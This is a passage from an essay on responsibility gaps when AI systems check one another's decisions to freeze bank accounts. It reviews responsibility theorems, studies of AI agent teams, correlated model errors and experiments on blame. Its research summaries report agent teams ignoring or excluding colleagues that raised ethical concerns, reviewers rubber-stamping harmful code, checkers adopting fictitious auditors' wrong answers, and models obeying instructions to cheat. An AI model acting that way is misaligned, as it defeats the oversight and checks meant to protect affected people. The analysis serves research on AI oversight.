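A more sweeping result appears in a 2026 preprint. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that once AI agents are sufficiently autonomous, no legitimate way of assigning responsibility to individuals exists. Better oversight, transparency or audits would not help unless they reduced the agents' autonomy. The argument rests on four axioms about how to divide responsibility for each type of outcome:

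1. **Attributability:** a party gets a share only if it had a causal effect on the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability:** a party's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share exceeds some minimum.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that if every AI agent in the loop has autonomy of at least L, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − L. With three members and an L of 0.7, each member's share of responsibility is at most 0.3, so the shares total at most 0.9, but completeness requires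 them to total 1. In general, the contradiction appears when L exceeds 1 − 1/n in a loop of n members, and it does not depend on the third axiom.

The arithmetic is right, but the axioms are doubtful. Completeness requires the parties' shares of responsibility to sum to 1, which conflicts with the case of the assassins and with Chockler and Halpern's measure. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom by citing the legal doctrine of joint and several liability. But that doctrine can make each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, which seems to count against the axiom.

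The foreseeability axiom is worse, because it conflicts with completeness even when one person acts alone, without any AI or feedback loop. A man who points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at somebody and pulls the trigger foresees death with a probability of one sixth. The axiom limits his share of responsibility for the death to one sixth, and completeness requires somebody else to bear the remaining five sixths, but nobody else is involved. The case also undermines the preprint's claim that a legitimate assignment always exists below the threshold. The proof assumes that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, which they need not do.

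The step that limits everyone's foresight also contains an error. A loop has at least two members, so the threshold is never below 0.5. Above the threshold, no member can assign a probability of one half or more to an outcome produced by the loop. But if only the loop affects whether the ministry freezes an account, then only the loop affects whether it leaves the account open, so the limit applies to both outcomes. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot both be below one half. The step therefore fails for any yes-or-no decision in exactly the cases where the theorem needs it. The mistake seems to be assuming that if nobody can follow an agent's reasoning, nobody can predict its decisions. An official may not understand B's reasoning at all and still know that it approves 90% of lists.

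Tibebu and Shemtaga report that 3,000 randomly generated systems matched their theory perfectly, but they calculated the unassigned share of responsibility with the theory's own formula. They acknowledge that the exercise tests only the model's internal consistency.

Even if the theorem were sound, it would not apply to the ministry as described. Case files go from A to B and C, then to the official and the banks, and nothing is sent back while the decision is being made. Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt such one-way arrangements, whatever the level of autonomy. The ministry would create a loop if it let the official rewrite and resubmit a refused file until C approved it, but that would be a bad procedure for simpler reasons. Tibebu and Shemtaga also accept that the impossibility disappears if one requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, which again raises the question of group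 agents.

### What the trees leave out

In all these models, a party is only a label on a branching point. The theorems concern only who can force which outcome, so they hold equally for a judge, a neural network and a turnstile. They cannot establish whether a party is a moral agent, and so whether anybody may blame it. The case in which C blocks last and is solely responsible may still contain the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described.

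Having the power to prevent an outcome is also not enough for blame. If the ministry gives the official the hurried veto described earlier, she becomes the last decider. She is then counterfactually responsible for whatever happens to a list that reaches her, while C is no longer responsible for its refusals because it can no longer guarantee approval. The ministry can therefore satisfy the model and still build a moral crumple zone by adding one official who has a formal veto but no real power.

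Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. That is sensible, but it changes the tree. C decided last, knowing that A and B had approved. C's developer decided perhaps a year earlier, without knowing what the other developers would build, so it could not have guaranteed that any list would pass. If responsibility passes to the developers, then, C's refusal of the rightful list, the only refusal that had a responsible party, becomes a void as well. All three developers are still counterfactually responsible for the wrongful freeze, but only because each could have built a checker that refuses everything.

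## Experiments on teams of AI systems

Even if a theorem shows that C had the power to refuse a list, only experiments can show whether systems like C use that power when others are checking too. Sagan feared that guards would relax because they had colleagues on duty, and AI systems might do something similar. They might also defer to each other's verdicts or miss the same wrongful lists. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, but not yet in a setting like the ministry.

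### Whether AI systems leave problems to each other

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of nine. An agent here is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions and tools, and the word implies nothing about moral agency. In each team, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. The coders worked in a shared folder but could not message each other. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the study covered five models from Anthropic.

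In the main task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents have 400 patient records, and the researchers test the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. In the task description, the researchers warn the agents that a missed case is fatal. The agents have a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000.

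No program can both stay within the budget and catch 95% of sepsis cases. The budget covers treatment for at most 14 of the 100 patients, which is half the number who have sepsis. Reaching 95% requires treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The finished program therefore shows which goal the agents favoured.

The safety score is the percentage of sepsis patients whom the program would treat. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents, which means 16 or 17 more missed cases on a test with 28 sepsis patients. Teams scored about 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The difference was small with two less capable models, about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

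A second task gave a weaker and different result. The agents built a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles, half of which are misinformation. The false articles tend to attract more views, so safety again conflicts with business. Teams scored lower here too, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A ministry could not have predicted these results by testing a single agent, and it could have learned little about how a team would do on one task from a good result on the other.

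The safety score also counts only failures to treat people who need it. A program that treated everybody would get a perfect score, and unnecessary treatment would appear only as a cost. In the ministry's case, this would be like counting wrongful freezes as errors and wrongful refusals only as a cost. A team with a higher safety score may have better judgment or just be more cautious.

### What the agents did when they saw the harm

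Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility in the psychologists' sense of failing to act when in a group. They had another AI model, Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any saw it miss sepsis patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. Sonnet also recorded when an agent said somebody else should fix the problem or argued that it needed no fixing. It had to support each finding with a verbatim quotation. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program less often than single agents did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the program when they did discover harm.

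The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could account for. Across 1,054 runs, single agents scored 24 points higher than ordinary teams. The difference fell to 18 points after controlling for whether anybody tested the program, to 17 after also controlling for whether anybody discovered harm, and to 4 after adding whether anybody attempted a fix. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

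Srinivasan and colleagues assigned runs to teams or single agents at random, so the 24-point gap is an effect of the arrangement. They did not assign the testing and fixing, however, so they say the 84% is not a causal estimate. The annotating model also had each program's final score before it read the transcripts, which may have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs. On the news task, the same analysis accounted for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation of the sepsis results, but something else must explain most of the gap on the news task.

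Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites others' work on its own initiative can do damage. A coder that finishes its own module and ignores the rest is behaving as its developer intended, so calling it negligent would be too simple. This makes it harder to judge a developer that trains C to attend only to harm, because the training that keeps C within its task may also stop it from reporting that the law behind a list has expired.

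### How teams got around a refusal

An earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), had found a gap between teams and single agents. It used versions of the same two programming tasks and ten business problems based on American enforcement actions. In one of the business problems, the client is a regional bank that wants to raise its profits. Countrywide Financial had done this through discriminatory lending, for which it paid a $355 million settlement.

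With Opus 4.1, single agents' business proposals scored 2.92 points higher than teams' proposals on a seven-point ethics scale derived from the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Some of this gap came from refusals, which received full marks and were more common among single agents. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

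The transcripts suggest how this happened. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but colleagues working on narrow tasks ignored these agents and then left them out of later emails. The rest of the team treated agents that refused to take part the same way, and finished the proposal without them. In the programming tasks, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer had built a fairly balanced system for ranking articles, but approved a colleague's script that maximised misinformation.

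The ministry's rule of unanimous approval deals with part of this problem, because nobody can finish a list by leaving C out of the conversation. This is a good reason to give a checker a veto instead of an advisory role, although a veto does not help if the checker approves work without examining it.

The gap varied by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared on the business problems and the sepsis task but remained as large as before on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Four researchers worked on both this study and *Aligning AI Teams*, and the later study took its data from the earlier one, so neither independently confirms the other.

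### Adding reviewers or appointing a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap. In some teams every coder had its own reviewer, in others the coders reviewed each other, and in others the manager reviewed everything. A coder could not finish its part until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably brought a team back to the level of a single agent, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This result should worry the ministry because these reviewers, like B and C, could withhold approval.

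Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap either. Teams did better when the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and authorized to change any file. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table gives average results for the sepsis task across all five models.

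| Arrangement | Points above an ordinary team | Points left after accounting for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The lead seems to work by getting somebody to test and repair the program. The document hardly changes how often that happens, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead makes each coder's decisions more cautious. The effects also vary widely between models. A safety lead raised the score by 79 points with Mythos Preview but made no difference with Opus 4.1. On the news task, teams with both a lead and the document came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. On the business problems,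 Opus 4.1 teams with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command did better than a single agent.

Both the safety lead and the coders who were all "personally responsible" had permission to fix anything. The difference seems to be that safety was one agent's job. Thompson's proposal to appoint specific people to monitor an organisation's structure rests on the same idea. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the experiment does not support the theorem that only an elected dictatorship avoids overlapping responsibility, because the theorem is about who could have prevented an outcome rather than whether anybody tries.

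The ministry could apply the finding without giving one system the final say. It could add a system to examine the whole decision, including the assumptions that A, B and C make about each other, and give it a veto like the others'. This would also make blame easier to place, because its developer could not say the problem was someone else's responsibility.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the ministry. Each team used a single model, and its members shared one goal and were building something together, whereas B and C come from different developers, follow different values and only judge what A proposes. A system trained to protect people's rights might consider an unjust list its responsibility, however narrow its instructions were. Or it might leave legal questions to B because B specialises in them.

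Shen and colleagues came closest to testing this by mixing ordinary agents with agents instructed to ignore ethics. As the share of ordinary agents rose, proposals became more ethical but less commercially effective. Teams whose agents all had the same kind of instructions often produced the best combinations of ethics and effectiveness. This suggests that disagreement within a team has drawbacks, but giving agents a different sentence of instructions is a poor substitute for training them differently.

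### Checkers that defer to each other

A checker might also approve a list because it knows that the others did. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested three models on a puzzle that requires finding an identification number by following three linked facts through hundreds of words of computer logs. Every prompt begins with a suggested answer that is wrong. Some versions also include a statement that named AI auditors, which do not exist, will check the answer. Versions with two or more auditors include a further statement that the auditors have all agreed on the wrong number.

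With no auditors, the models adopted the wrong number in at most 2% of trials. With two auditors who supposedly agreed, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 1.00 to 0.43 when the surrounding text came from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and from 1.00 to 0.23 when it came from a programming test. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.97 to 0.59 on the GAIA version. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 1.00 on both versions. In a third version, it solved only about half the puzzles, with or without the auditors.

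These results look more like conformity than the bystander effect in the paper's title. If the models had been leaving the work to others, adding one auditor with no stated opinion should have made them less accurate, but in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text it changed accuracy by no more than 0.04. The exception was GPT-5.4 on the third version, where accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.25. The model seldom adopted the wrong number there, so it may have been leaving the work to the auditor.

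Shehata and Li also propose a "Sovereignty Decay Law", by which accuracy declines exponentially as "social load" increases. The load is a sum over the auditors, weighted by each one's position, authority and kinship with the model. Shehata and Li assume the exponential shape. They also use accuracy itself to measure the load and do not fit the weights to their data, so the experiment could hardly have contradicted the law. Accuracy usually rose again as the number of auditors increased from two to five. They correctly point out that the mix of auditors also changed, but that leaves the law untested.

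Their "Interaction Depth Limit" has a similar problem. They conclude that GPT-5.4 breaks down at about two auditors, but two was also the smallest number of auditors that the prompt described as agreeing on a wrong answer. A single auditor endorsing that answer might have done as much harm.

The measurements still indicate which auditors lower a model's accuracy most. With the GAIA text and five auditors, Gemini's accuracy was 0.64 when all five were named as Gemini models, 0.80 when all were named as GPT models, and 0.87 when the group included all three families. On the programming text, GPT-5.4 was also less accurate with five GPT auditors than with five Claude auditors, but on GAIA it was more accurate with the GPT auditors. Since the auditors were only names in a prompt, these figures show how a model responds to names from its own family, not whether models from the same family make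 the same mistakes.

On the programming text, GPT-5.4 often cited most of the relevant facts in its written reasoning and then gave the auditors' answer. If B did this in the ministry, an inquiry might find the evidence against a freeze in B's own records, directly above its approval. B's developer could not then claim that the case file was too difficult, but could point out that the ministry had needlessly shown B the other verdicts.

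Hiding the verdicts is easy, but in the formal models it leaves nobody counterfactually responsible for a wrongful refusal, just as simultaneous decisions do. Better protection against conformity probably matters more to the people on the list than a clearer answer about who could have done otherwise.

Longer interactions may produce effects that tests of a single system would not reveal. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that conformity could push populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction can strengthen the models' biases, create new ones or reverse their individual preferences, and that these effects do not change in a simple way as the group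 grows. A ministry that lets its checkers discuss each case should therefore retest the group whenever it adds a member.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

Even checkers that never communicate can fail together if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies.

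These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A checker reviewing a wrongful list has only one wrong answer available, which is to approve it. The ministry therefore needs to know how often B and C will both be wrong about the same list, and these percentages do not measure that.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, because both are usually right. The measure is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It equals 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their answers converge. Among 130 models, the more capable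 ones made more similar mistakes, even though the paper compared only models from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. For all nine judges, similarity still predicted the marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A checker that resembles the system it checks may therefore be too lenient towards that system's proposals, even if the two have different brand names. The researchers concede that their results are correlations and that they had to use multiple-choice questions to measure similarity.

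In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimate the probability of a "yes" answer to 568 questions about real events from a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise".

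That conclusion goes too far. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin would then have perfectly correlated errors, although neither is biased. Some of the 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have predicted from the prompt, which contained a title and a short background. Missing information is still a risk for the ministry, which compiles the case file. Three checkers that read the same incomplete file will be wrong about the same people, however differently their developers trained them.

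Studies of AI judges give figures that apply more directly to a panel of checkers. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) converts correlation into a number of "effective votes" with the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one.

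*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families seems to have reduced the shared errors but did not remove them. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, three checkers would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.39 and 2.0 at 0.24. Buying from several developers therefore helps the ministry, but it still gets fewer than three independent opinions.

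### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose the ministry adds a third checker to B and C, and each of the three misses 10% of wrongful lists. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same wrongful list 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in every 1,000 wrongful lists on average.

Suppose instead that all three checkers share half of their misses, for example because no current model recognises a certain type of forged invoice. All three then miss the same 5% of wrongful lists. Each also misses another 5% at random, which is 5.3% of the remaining lists. The probability that a wrongful list is among the remaining 95% and all three miss it is 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.053, or about 0.01%. The total is 5.01%, so 50 wrongful lists in 1,000 get through instead of one.

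The table also includes the opposite failure, blocking a rightful list. It assumes that each checker blocks 10% of rightful lists and that the checkers share half of these errors too. The last row assumes that one in ten of A's lists is wrongful.

| Three checkers | Independent errors | Half of errors common to all |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful lists that pass | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Rightful lists that at least one checker blocks | 27% | 19% |
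| Chance that an approved list is wrongful | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 150 |

With a single checker, about 1 in 80 approved lists would be wrongful. If the checkers share half their errors, requiring two more approvals cuts that risk by less than half, although an official who assumed the checkers were independent would think it had fallen eightyfold. Adding more checkers does not help. With ten, 5% of wrongful lists still pass, and the share of rightful lists blocked by at least one checker rises to 45%.

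The assumption that half the errors are shared is invented but not extreme. It implies a correlation of 0.47 between any two checkers' errors, compared with 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. At 0.39, B and C alone would let through about 45 of 1,000 wrongful lists, compared with ten if their errors were independent.

However, correlations between pairs do not determine how often all three checkers fail together. With a correlation of 0.47 between each pair, the joint miss rate could be as high as 5.3% or as low as 0.5%. The low figure is possible if B shares one set of blind spots with C and another set with the third checker, but very few with both. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, an average measure of independence can also overlook a check that helps only in a small, identifiable group of cases. A simple comparison of names with the land registry might be redundant for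 most lists and still catch the few whose errors every language model misses.

### What a ministry could have known

Researchers have been publishing evidence since 2025 that models from different companies share errors. After a wrongful freeze, a ministry might tell the inquiry that it had bought its systems from separate companies and could not have known that they would all fail on the same list. By Thompson's standard, the published evidence is enough to defeat that plea. If the ministry estimated its risk by multiplying the three systems' error rates, it wrongly assumed that their errors were independent, a mistake its own statisticians could have corrected.

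The ministry can still make a narrower defence, that it could not have learned its own joint miss rate from these studies. They used exam questions and forecasts, not case files, and many of the models in the 2025 studies are obsolete. A published correlation of 0.39 does not show whether the ministry's rate was 0.5% or 5%. Newer models are not obviously safer in this respect, since both 2025 studies found that better models were more alike, but nobody can work out the right figure from results for older models. The ministry should have known that it needed to measure the rate itself.

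If it did so and found 5%, it could no longer plead ignorance and would have to argue that the risk was justified, for example because human clerks had missed more wrongful lists. That argument would be much easier to make if the figure were 0.5%. None of this counts against the official who sent the list, because her managers told her that three approvals meant three independent checks.

The developers' responsibility depends on what they disclosed. B's developer cannot run a joint test without C's answers. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues could run their studies because public leaderboards had released each model's answer to each question, and Goel and colleagues urge developers to publish such data along with overall scores. The ministry's tender could require every bidder to hand over its system's verdict on each test list. A developer that refused could hardly claim to be surprised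 by how often the systems failed together.

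## Experiments on whom people blame

A ministry that measures its joint miss rate knows how often to expect a wrongful freeze, but not whom a jury, the public or its own staff will blame for one. Researchers have studied blame mostly by describing accidents to people and asking them to judge the parties. These experiments can show whom people tend to blame but not whether the blame is deserved, because people may be mistaken, as they are when they put an operator in a moral crumple zone.

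### What happens to blame that an AI cannot bear

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which generative AI was involved in accidental harm, such as the loss of a business's files or the leak of an unpublished manuscript. The participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

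Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants who thought everyday AI systems had more of a mind were at most slightly more likely to do this.

Three participants happened to give identical first answers in the manuscript case, and their second answers show what can happen to the AI's share.

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
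|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the deployer. The second kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions as before. The third gave the deployer less fault than at first, although there was now more fault to divide among the three.

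Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI to the victim or the user, and they measure this in two ways. The absolute measure compares the second answer with one in which the deployer takes over the AI's entire share. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had assigned the AI some fault, or 73%. The proportional measure counts a leak only if the victim or the user ends up with more than their old proportion of the total, which happened in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. It excludes two verdicts that assigned the AI all the fault, because they leave no proportions to preserve. The second participant's answer is a leak by the absolute measure only, and the third participant's is a leak by both.

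The range is so wide because the measures rest on different assumptions about who should inherit the AI's fault, so a larger sample would not narrow it. Under the absolute measure, the deployer must answer for the AI as an employer answers for an employee. Under the proportional measure, the AI's share is divided among the other parties in proportion to their fault, as American courts often do with a bankrupt defendant's share. The proportional measure gives an awkward result for one participant, who assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted business files and saw no reason to blame the company behind it separately. By this measure, the company should inherit nothing, and the victim and the user can absorb all 65 points without any being counted as a leak.

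The study also had no control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. People often give different numbers when asked again, so some of the change may be due to inconsistency.

If jurors treated the ministry the same way, some of the blame for B's approval might shift to the official, or even to a man on the list who had kept poor records. It could also shift to A's or C's developer. Nguyen and colleagues could not observe blame shifting to another developer, because each of their cases had only one AI system and one company.

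In a final phase, participants divided the fault again while a calculator converted their percentages into money. Some were told of rules under which a small change could decide whether the victim received anything. Only 10 of 258 verdicts under such rules crossed the decisive threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that was not told about them. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to secure compensation, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could let a victim recover the whole loss from any one careless company or user without leading many jurors to invent fault. Such a rule would help when blame shifts to a user with little money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

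### When a human and an AI swap roles

Participants who divide 100% of the blame among several parties have to take blame from one party to give it to another. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, avoided this by having people in Britain and the United States rate each party separately from 0 to 100. Participants rated how much each party caused the outcome, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the harm, and also judged how likely the harm would have been without that party.

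In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. The versions differed in how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. In a third version, the AI sought money on its own initiative to gain influence. Blame was almost the same as in the second version, although an AI that pursues power is surely more alarming than one that chooses a bad way to carry out a request.

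In another study, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table compares the blame ratings.

| Story | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders AI to hack | Human: 87 | AI: 47 |
| AI orders human to hack | AI: 57 | Human: 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | Human: 50 | AI: 74 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | AI: 26 | Human: 94 |

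In every role, participants blamed a human more than an AI that did the same thing. The difference was largest, at 40 points, for the one who hacked under orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human, who can refuse such an order. The difference in blame could reflect a bias or a sound moral distinction, and the ratings don't show which. If their explanation is right, people might blame checkers more than they blamed the AI in this story, since the ministry bought B and C for their ability to refuse.

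Carro and Lagnado then added a developer to the scenarios. In the version where the user orders the hacking, the developer had found in testing that its system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave this developer 78 points of blame, not far below the malicious user. In the version where the user asks only for money, the developer had skipped the tests, and participants judged it about as harshly. Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, most clearly where the user had asked only for money. The drop is surprising because in the new version the user also left the AI unsupervised.

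A ministry's managers might therefore benefit if an inquiry exposed a reckless developer. But on the view illustrated by the mayor's two assassins, one party's culpability does not reduce another's.

Splitting the AI had a similar effect. In the last study, a language model planned the hacking and a separate software tool carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when there was one AI. The language model received 70 and the tool 79, each roughly as much as the single AI had received. If this carries over to the ministry, every system it adds could make its staff look less blameworthy, even if they acted no differently.

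That conclusion is tentative. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups for different studies instead of assigning people to them at random, and the groups' average ages were about 38 and 45. Splitting the AI also made little difference when the user had ordered the hacking, and neither story included one part of the AI checking the other.

### A driver and a monitor that both fail

An older experiment with cars more closely resembles checking. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) told 786 Americans about a car with a main driver and a second driver who had to watch the first and correct any error. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the second fails to intervene, much as a checker fails to stop a wrongful list. In the other, the main driver is on a safe course and the second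 overrides it, killing a pedestrian, much as a checker blocks a rightful list. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

When the second driver wrongly overrode the main driver, the second driver received 81 to 87 points, whether human or machine, and the innocent main driver received about 20. When both drivers failed in cars with one human and one machine, the human received 73 to 78 points and the machine 53 to 57. When both failed in cars with two machines, each received about 68.

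So people blamed the machine that failed to intervene as much as the machine that made the original mistake. If they judged the ministry's systems the same way, C's developer would gain little by saying that C was only a checker. A machine also received 11 to 15 points less blame when its partner was human, which suggests that a human in the chain draws attention away from the machines. But the experiment with the two-machine car leaves out much of what makes the ministry's case difficult. Participants could rate only the two drivers, not the companies that made them, and nothing suggested that the machines followed different values.

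Awad and colleagues feared that the public would react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars. But *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. The two results are compatible because the later study compared an automated vehicle with a human driver, whereas the earlier one found reduced blame when a human and a machine shared control and both failed.

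When a person shares control with an automated system, people blame the person even if they have a good excuse. Participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* accepted that a driver whose mind had wandered was less able to intervene, but still put most of the blame on that driver. The official with 1.2 seconds for each name might be blamed in the same way.

People's judgments may also depend on whether a decision lets something happen or stops it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. A human reviewer who wrongly protected the fraud ring's accounts might therefore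 face more blame than a checker that did the same, though findings about a drone strike may not apply to decisions about bank accounts.

With several AI systems, a bad reputation could also spread from one to the others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,400 participants, some of whom were told about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work. Participants came to expect worse conduct from AI systems in general when the assistant was a named AI, but did not think worse of humans in general when it was a named human. The experiments measured moral expectations, not blame for a particular harm. Still, a scandal over B could damage trust in C even if C had correctly refused the list.

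### People who give the instructions

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worried that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on cheating that gives that worry some support. Participants reported the results of ten die rolls and were paid one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

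About 95% of participants who reported their own rolls were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program. When they had to specify what it should report for each possible roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose a set of example reports to train it on, about 50% chose the honest set. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

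Köbis and colleagues explain this by arguing that cheating troubles people less when they never have to say explicitly that they want it. That fits the difference between the dial and the explicit rules, but it doesn't fully explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people still had to spell out every false report, a drop the researchers had not expected. Their questions about participants' moral emotions also produced no clear pattern, so the experiment is better evidence of what people did than of how responsible they felt.

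The ministry could create the same temptation by giving system A a dial for how much money to recover. A minister could then turn the dial up without ordering an unlawful freeze. Requiring the minister to write down which kinds of evidence justify a freeze would make such an instruction harder to disown.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether human and AI agents would follow instructions that people wrote in ordinary language. Human agents followed only roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. AI agents followed about 95% in the die game and about 60% in a second game about tax evasion. This supports Anthropic's concern that replacing people with AI removes people who might have refused. But the models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Adding an explicit ban on false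 reports to the end of the user's instructions also reduced cheating considerably. And each agent worked alone, so the study did not show whether a second AI would have stopped the first.

### People who check after a machine

Because three systems have already approved a list, the official and the ministry's other staff might also feel less responsible for it, check it less carefully, or both.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied the feeling of responsibility by having 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had disabled actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

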